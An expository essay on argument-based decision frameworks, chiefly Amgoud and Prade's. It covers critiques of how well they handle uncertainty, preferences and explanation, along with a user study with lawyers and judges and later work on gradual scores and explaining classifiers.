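When a choice involves several criteria, such as a job candidate's academic level and experience, an argument needs to show which criterion it concerns. In the 2005 version, as Ouerdane and colleagues describe it, an argument consists of a support, an option, a criterion and a goal. For a candidate with a mark of 15, the support is the mark, the option is hiring the candidate, the criterion is academic level and the goal is a mark of at least 14. The 2009 article also restates several principles from multiple-criteria decision making in terms of arguments.

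In 2012, Visser, Hindriks and Jonker objected in *Argumentation-Based Qualitative Preference Modelling with Incomplete and Uncertain Information* that Amgoud and Prade's approach to decisions with multiple criteria assumes consistent, fully certain and complete knowledge. This is a serious restriction because the acceptance step then has no conflicts among beliefs to resolve.

An example from Visser and colleagues can show what is at stake. Paul is looking for a house. Size, a garden and closeness to work matter most to him, and equally. Nearby shops and quiet come next, and being detached comes last. The table shows how many of these attributes each house has:

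| House | Top rank | Middle rank | Bottom rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Villa | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cottage | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A rank-by-rank count puts the apartment first, the villa second and the cottage last, although the cottage has the most attributes overall. One of the apartment's two top-rank attributes is that it is close to Paul's work. If Paul does not know this, the apartment falls to last place when he treats the attribute as absent and stays first when he treats it as present. A principle that only counts attributes gives him no guidance on which to do. Visser and colleagues respond with explicit strategies for incomplete and uncertain information, and avoid putting the certainty of a fact and the importance of an attribute on a common scale.

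## What the arguments explain to a user

If Paul asks why the apartment ranked first, a program that counted its attributes can at least show him which ones it counted. Much of the case for deciding by arguments is that it allows such explanations. Ouerdane and colleagues expect a method that resembles the way people deliberate to give the user a good choice along with the reasons for it, "in a format that is easy to grasp".

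This promise depends on four premises: the program computes its choice from arguments, it can show those arguments to the user, people deliberate by weighing pros and cons, and people who see the pros and cons behind a choice understand it.

Amgoud and Prade designed their two-step framework so that a decision principle uses only the accepted arguments and their strengths, which means nothing else can produce the recommendation. For the pessimistic formula, the link between arguments and choice depends instead on a theorem they proved in 2004. The matching theorem for the optimistic formula does not hold in general.

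Whether a program can usefully show its arguments depends on how many there are. Ten independent forecasts of rain and five independent ways for rain to spoil a picnic make fifty arguments against the picnic under the 2004 definition, because each combination is a separate minimal support. Someone has to choose which ones to display. Under the pessimistic criterion, the obvious choice is the strongest argument for an option, since it alone determines the option's value. A principle that counts arguments doesn't single one out in this way.

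Dubois and colleagues write that when people deliberate, they often rank the pros and cons and focus on the most salient ones, although Bonnefon and Fargier's experiment favoured rules that count them. But only tests on users can show whether people understand a program's arguments, because someone who weighs pros and cons every day may still be unable to follow fifty formal ones.

### Three questions a user can ask

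Amgoud and Prade's 2006 complaint about formulas covers two separate questions: why an option is good, and why it is better than another. A user may also want to know why the program compared the options the way it did.

The framework is best equipped to explain why an option is good. Suppose a program recommends Job A, which has a very high salary and a long commute, over Job B, which has flexible hours and good colleagues. If a user asks why A is good, the program can show the accepted argument about the salary. If someone had doubted the salary figure, the program can also show that doubt and the contract that rebutted it.

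The 2004 grades can mislead a user. The reason given for taking an umbrella is about staying dry, but its strength comes from the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, which the argument doesn't mention. Amgoud's 2005 grades avoid this problem.

To explain why job A is better than job B, the program must state its principle as well as its arguments, because the same arguments can favour either job under different principles. If the program compared only the strongest pros, a complete answer would be "A's best point is stronger than B's best point, and this program ignores everything else." Many users would find the second half more informative. A non-polar principle makes the answer harder to give, because someone has to separate the merged arguments to find out which ones mattered.

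This gap matters because most people who ask "why A?" probably want to know why A rather than some B. *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, 2021) reports this as one of the conclusions of Miller's review of philosophy and psychology.

If a user asks why the program compared options by their strongest pro and not by a net count of pros and cons, it has no argument to display. Epistemic arguments are about the world and practical arguments are about options, so neither type can support a principle for comparing options. Whoever set up the program has to explain that choice.

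### Reasons found afterwards

Arguments that justify "an already adopted choice", in the words of the abstract of *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, may have no connection with how anyone reached that choice. Suppose a manager hires a candidate because they are cousins, and the cousin happens to have a mark of 15. A program can justify the decision by arguing that the mark is 15, the goal is at least 14, and hiring this candidate therefore meets the goal. Every premise is true and nothing defeats the argument, even though it played no part in the manager's decision.

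Vassiliades and colleagues repeat a distinction from earlier work on systems that reason from past cases. Transparency means explaining how a system reached its answer, and justification means explaining why the answer is a good one. The argument from the cousin's mark offers a justification for the answer but doesn't show how the system reached it.

*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of argument-based methods in explainable AI, sorts explanations by their relation to the model. An explanation is intrinsic if the model already works by arguments. Otherwise it is post-hoc and represents the model either completely or approximately. The survey classes Amgoud and Prade's 2009 framework as intrinsic.

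That is right for the two-step framework, where the arguments shown are the ones that produced the choice. The earlier work on possibilistic formulas is closer to the complete post-hoc kind. A program could compute the pessimistic values state by state and build the arguments only when a user asks. The arguments would still match the choice because, by the 2004 theorem, any change in the certainty of rain that altered the formula's value would alter the strength of the best argument by the same amount. An explanation built afterwards can therefore be faithful if someone has proved that it matches the model, which nobody could do for the cousin's mark.

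Čyras and colleagues also write that in the 2009 framework the graphs of arguments and attacks are the explanations. Such a graph covers less than a user would want, because in the two-step design practical arguments for rival options do not attack each other. No arrow connects Job A's salary with Job B's flexible hours, for example. The user can trace why a belief was accepted or rejected, but the comparison between the jobs happens outside the graph.

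Zhong, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *An Explainable Multi-Attribute Decision Model based on Argumentation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their table of earlier systems lists "N/A" under explanation for the 2009 framework, and they wrote that Amgoud and Prade rank options by counting arguments without explaining the pairwise comparisons. "Counting" is too narrow, since several of the principles in the 2009 article use only the strongest argument. They did name the framework among the few whose output counts as rational in some decision-theoretic sense. The disagreement about explanation is mostly about what the word means. Čyras and colleagues credit the framework with providing the material for an explanation, while Zhong and colleagues wanted finished sentences that a lawyer could read.

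### Arguing about the preferences themselves

Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias work on decision aiding, in which an analyst helps a client both formulate and solve a problem. They objected that *An argumentation-based approach to multiple criteria decision* treats preferences as fixed and does not justify its combining rule.

They care about this because, in their view, clients often cannot say clearly at the start what their problem is or what they prefer, and they revise both as the model takes shape. The analyst's questions can also introduce assumptions that the client may never have accepted. For example, asking how much someone would pay for a safer device presupposes that money can make up for danger. An explanation that begins with a finished list of goals comes too late to help with either problem.

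Fox and Parsons's older calculus did allow such disputes. In it, an argument that an outcome is good has its own stated grounds, separate from the grounds for expecting the outcome. If a candidate's mark of 14 counts in the candidate's favour, the grounds might be the recruiter's statement that marks of 12 or more are good, and a colleague could challenge that statement. Ouerdane and colleagues say that, among those they compare, only Fox and Parsons represent this step explicitly, although they add that the two did not develop the idea far.

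To remedy this, Ouerdane and colleagues propose a hierarchy of argument schemes. A scheme is a template for a common type of reasoning that states its premises and lists critical questions. An argument that fits the template fails if any of those questions lacks an adequate answer. The schemes cover each step of an evaluation, including the step that combines the criteria, so a user can also question the principle behind a decision. For example, if a program prefers one candidate because that candidate wins on a weighted majority of criteria, the recruiter could ask whether a majority should prevail when the winner falls below the minimum on one criterion.

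Amgoud and Prade could reply that they and Bonnefon presented the 2005 paper as a first tentative work, and that the 2009 article covers a wider range of principles. The wider range adds flexibility but strengthens the objection, because a user with more principles to choose from has more need of a reason to choose one. They could also say that a recruiter who dislikes the boundary at 12 can move it and run the program again. That would show how much depends on the boundary, but it would not record why the recruiter moved it.

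Amgoud and Prade could best reply that justification has to stop somewhere, because a critic can also question the premises used to defend weighted majority, and no program can defend every premise. But where it stops should depend on what people are likely to dispute. Recruiters may agree on every candidate's marks and still disagree about how much the marks should count, and the 2005 version lets them argue only about the marks.

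### The claim to be first

Zhong and colleagues repeat Amgoud and Prade's claim to have proposed the first general and abstract framework of its kind, but they qualify it with "to the best of our knowledge", leave out "abstract", and add that the framework is also for explaining. *Explaining rational decision making by arguing* (Toni, 2017) places the article in a line of work on argument-based decisions that began in the early 1990s with John Fox, Paul Krause and Simon Ambler.

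The closest earlier work came from Toulouse. IRIT's list of Amgoud's publications includes a 2005 conference paper called *A general argumentation framework for inference and decision making*, and Vesic's 2008 thesis under Amgoud has "abstract argumentation framework" in its title. The 2008 model by Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis was also a general method, but it used only arguments in favour. The claim to be first is plausible if it means that no earlier publication had combined abstract arguments, a separate acceptance step and all three classes of principle, but too strong if it means that nobody had yet treated decisions by argument in general terms.

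### A test with lawyers and judges

Later researchers have put more work into what the user sees. One approach is to match the explanation to the audience. A program can produce two kinds of explanation from the same decision. A lean explanation lists the goals the chosen option meets and sometimes mentions the alternatives, while an argumentative explanation follows the process that led to the choice.

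Zhong and colleagues built a system of this general kind and tested it with professionals. Their model starts from two tables, one listing which attributes each option has and the other listing which attributes achieve which goals. An option is a candidate for best if no other option achieves all the same goals and more. The model ranks candidates higher if they have fewer redundant attributes, which are those that serve none of the goals. For example, if two strong swimmers want to join a school's water polo team and one also plays rugby, the model ranks the other higher, because rugby doesn't help with water polo and could cause injuries.

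The system translates the tables into arguments and produces a debate tree, in which one side defends an option against every objection from the other side. It then puts the relevant parts of the tree into sentence templates. In one example, the options are past theft cases, and the best option is the one most similar to a new case. The system explains that case 97 is better than case 245 because the defendant in case 97 was older than 18, as the goal required, and the defendant in case 245 was not.

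Thirty-three lawyers and judges from seven institutions in Guangzhou and Foshan each completed three tasks. Each task had a new theft case and three real past cases. The participants rated the system's recommendation, its written explanation and its debate tree from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Average rating | Positive share of non-neutral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended case is the most similar | 3.90 | 87% |
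| The written explanation is useful | 3.85 | 83% |
| The debate tree is useful | 3.40 | 71% |
| The written explanation is more useful than the tree | 3.83 | 93% |

Of the participants who picked a most similar case, 97%, 84% and 97% in the three tasks picked the one the system recommended. Guessing among the three cases would have produced about 33%. These results lend some support to the principle behind the recommendations, at least for simple theft cases.

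Participants rated the sentences 0.44 points higher than the trees, although both displays came from the same arguments. The difference only just reached statistical significance, with a test statistic of 2.08 against a threshold of 2.037, and opinions of the trees varied more. This result bears directly on Amgoud and Prade's promise. It seems that a program can show its arguments and still leave some readers struggling, so part of explaining is selecting and wording them.

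The ratings are weak evidence of understanding because participants gave only their opinions of usefulness. They knew the experiment was meant to evaluate the researchers' method, which may have made them generous, and they had been given only a basic idea of how to read the trees. A harder test would have included some bad recommendations to see whether the explanations helped people catch them.

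The experiment also did not test Amgoud and Prade's arguments, which have certainty levels and priorities that a user must interpret. In Zhong and colleagues' model, all goals count equally and every fact is certain. Some participants suggested letting goals differ in importance, as Amgoud and Prade had already done. Adding priorities would make the explanations longer and probably harder to follow.

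### Scores that always produce a winner

Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, cite the 2009 article for the point that many applications need a single decision, but a qualitative framework may return several options that nothing beats, or none. With the two jobs, for example, comparing their pros and cons separately doesn't settle which one to choose.

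Civit and colleagues prefer to give every argument a number between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments raise an option's score and attacking arguments lower it. Users find it hard to choose the arguments' numbers, so the method derives them from the user's ranking of the arguments.

Their example is a robot that must decide whether to feed a patient slowly or fast. Eating slowly avoids stress, but it is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece. Eating fast carries a small risk of swallowing problems. If every argument starts at 0.5, fast scores 0.505 and slow scores 0.5. If the patient ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the arguments might start at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, and slow then scores 0.54 and fast 0.45.

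The robot now has a decision in both cases, but "0.505 against 0.5" doesn't explain it any better than "3 against 0" explained the umbrella decision. The user can still inspect the arguments and see what each contributed, but the result may also depend on the gaps between the numbers. Three evenly spaced ranks might get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the user prefers the top rank much more strongly, and a "much stronger" preference counts three times as much as an ordinary one, the numbers become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Civit and colleagues suggest asking the user for that ratio. Few patients will have a view on whether safety exceeds relaxation by three times as much as relaxation exceeds enjoyment, so the user who couldn't answer the question about the principle now faces a similar one about spacing.

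### When the model contains no arguments

Amgoud later worked on explaining classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse. Amgoud and Mathieu Serrurier had already published *Arguing and explaining classifications* in 2007. The title *Explaining black-box classifiers*, in the publication list from IRIT (2024), indicates that by 2023 Amgoud was working on classifiers whose workings the user cannot inspect or follow.

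The classifier did not reach its answer by weighing arguments, so someone has to construct arguments separately to explain it. Čyras and colleagues describe a method by Sendi and colleagues that extracts rules from a group of neural networks and uses arguments built from those rules to explain the networks' output. They class the method as approximate, meaning that the arguments represent the networks only incompletely.

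Suppose a loan classifier uses three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether they have a steady job, debts and savings. It refuses someone with debts, and the explanation is "because of the debts". If this means that debts alone are enough for a refusal, the classifier must refuse all four kinds of applicant who have debts, whatever their job and savings. Seeing three of the four refused doesn't prove that the fourth would be. With twenty facts, there are more than half a million kinds of applicant with debts, and trying them all soon becomes impractical.

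In Amgoud and Prade's framework, an argument fails when another argument defeats one of its premises. An argument about a classifier can also fail by citing a good reason that played no part in the classifier's decision. Every lender may agree that debts are an excellent reason to refuse a loan, but the classifier may have refused this applicant for having no savings. To expose the mistake, someone would have to change the applicant's savings and run the classifier again to see whether the answer changed, because no counterargument about lending would reveal it.
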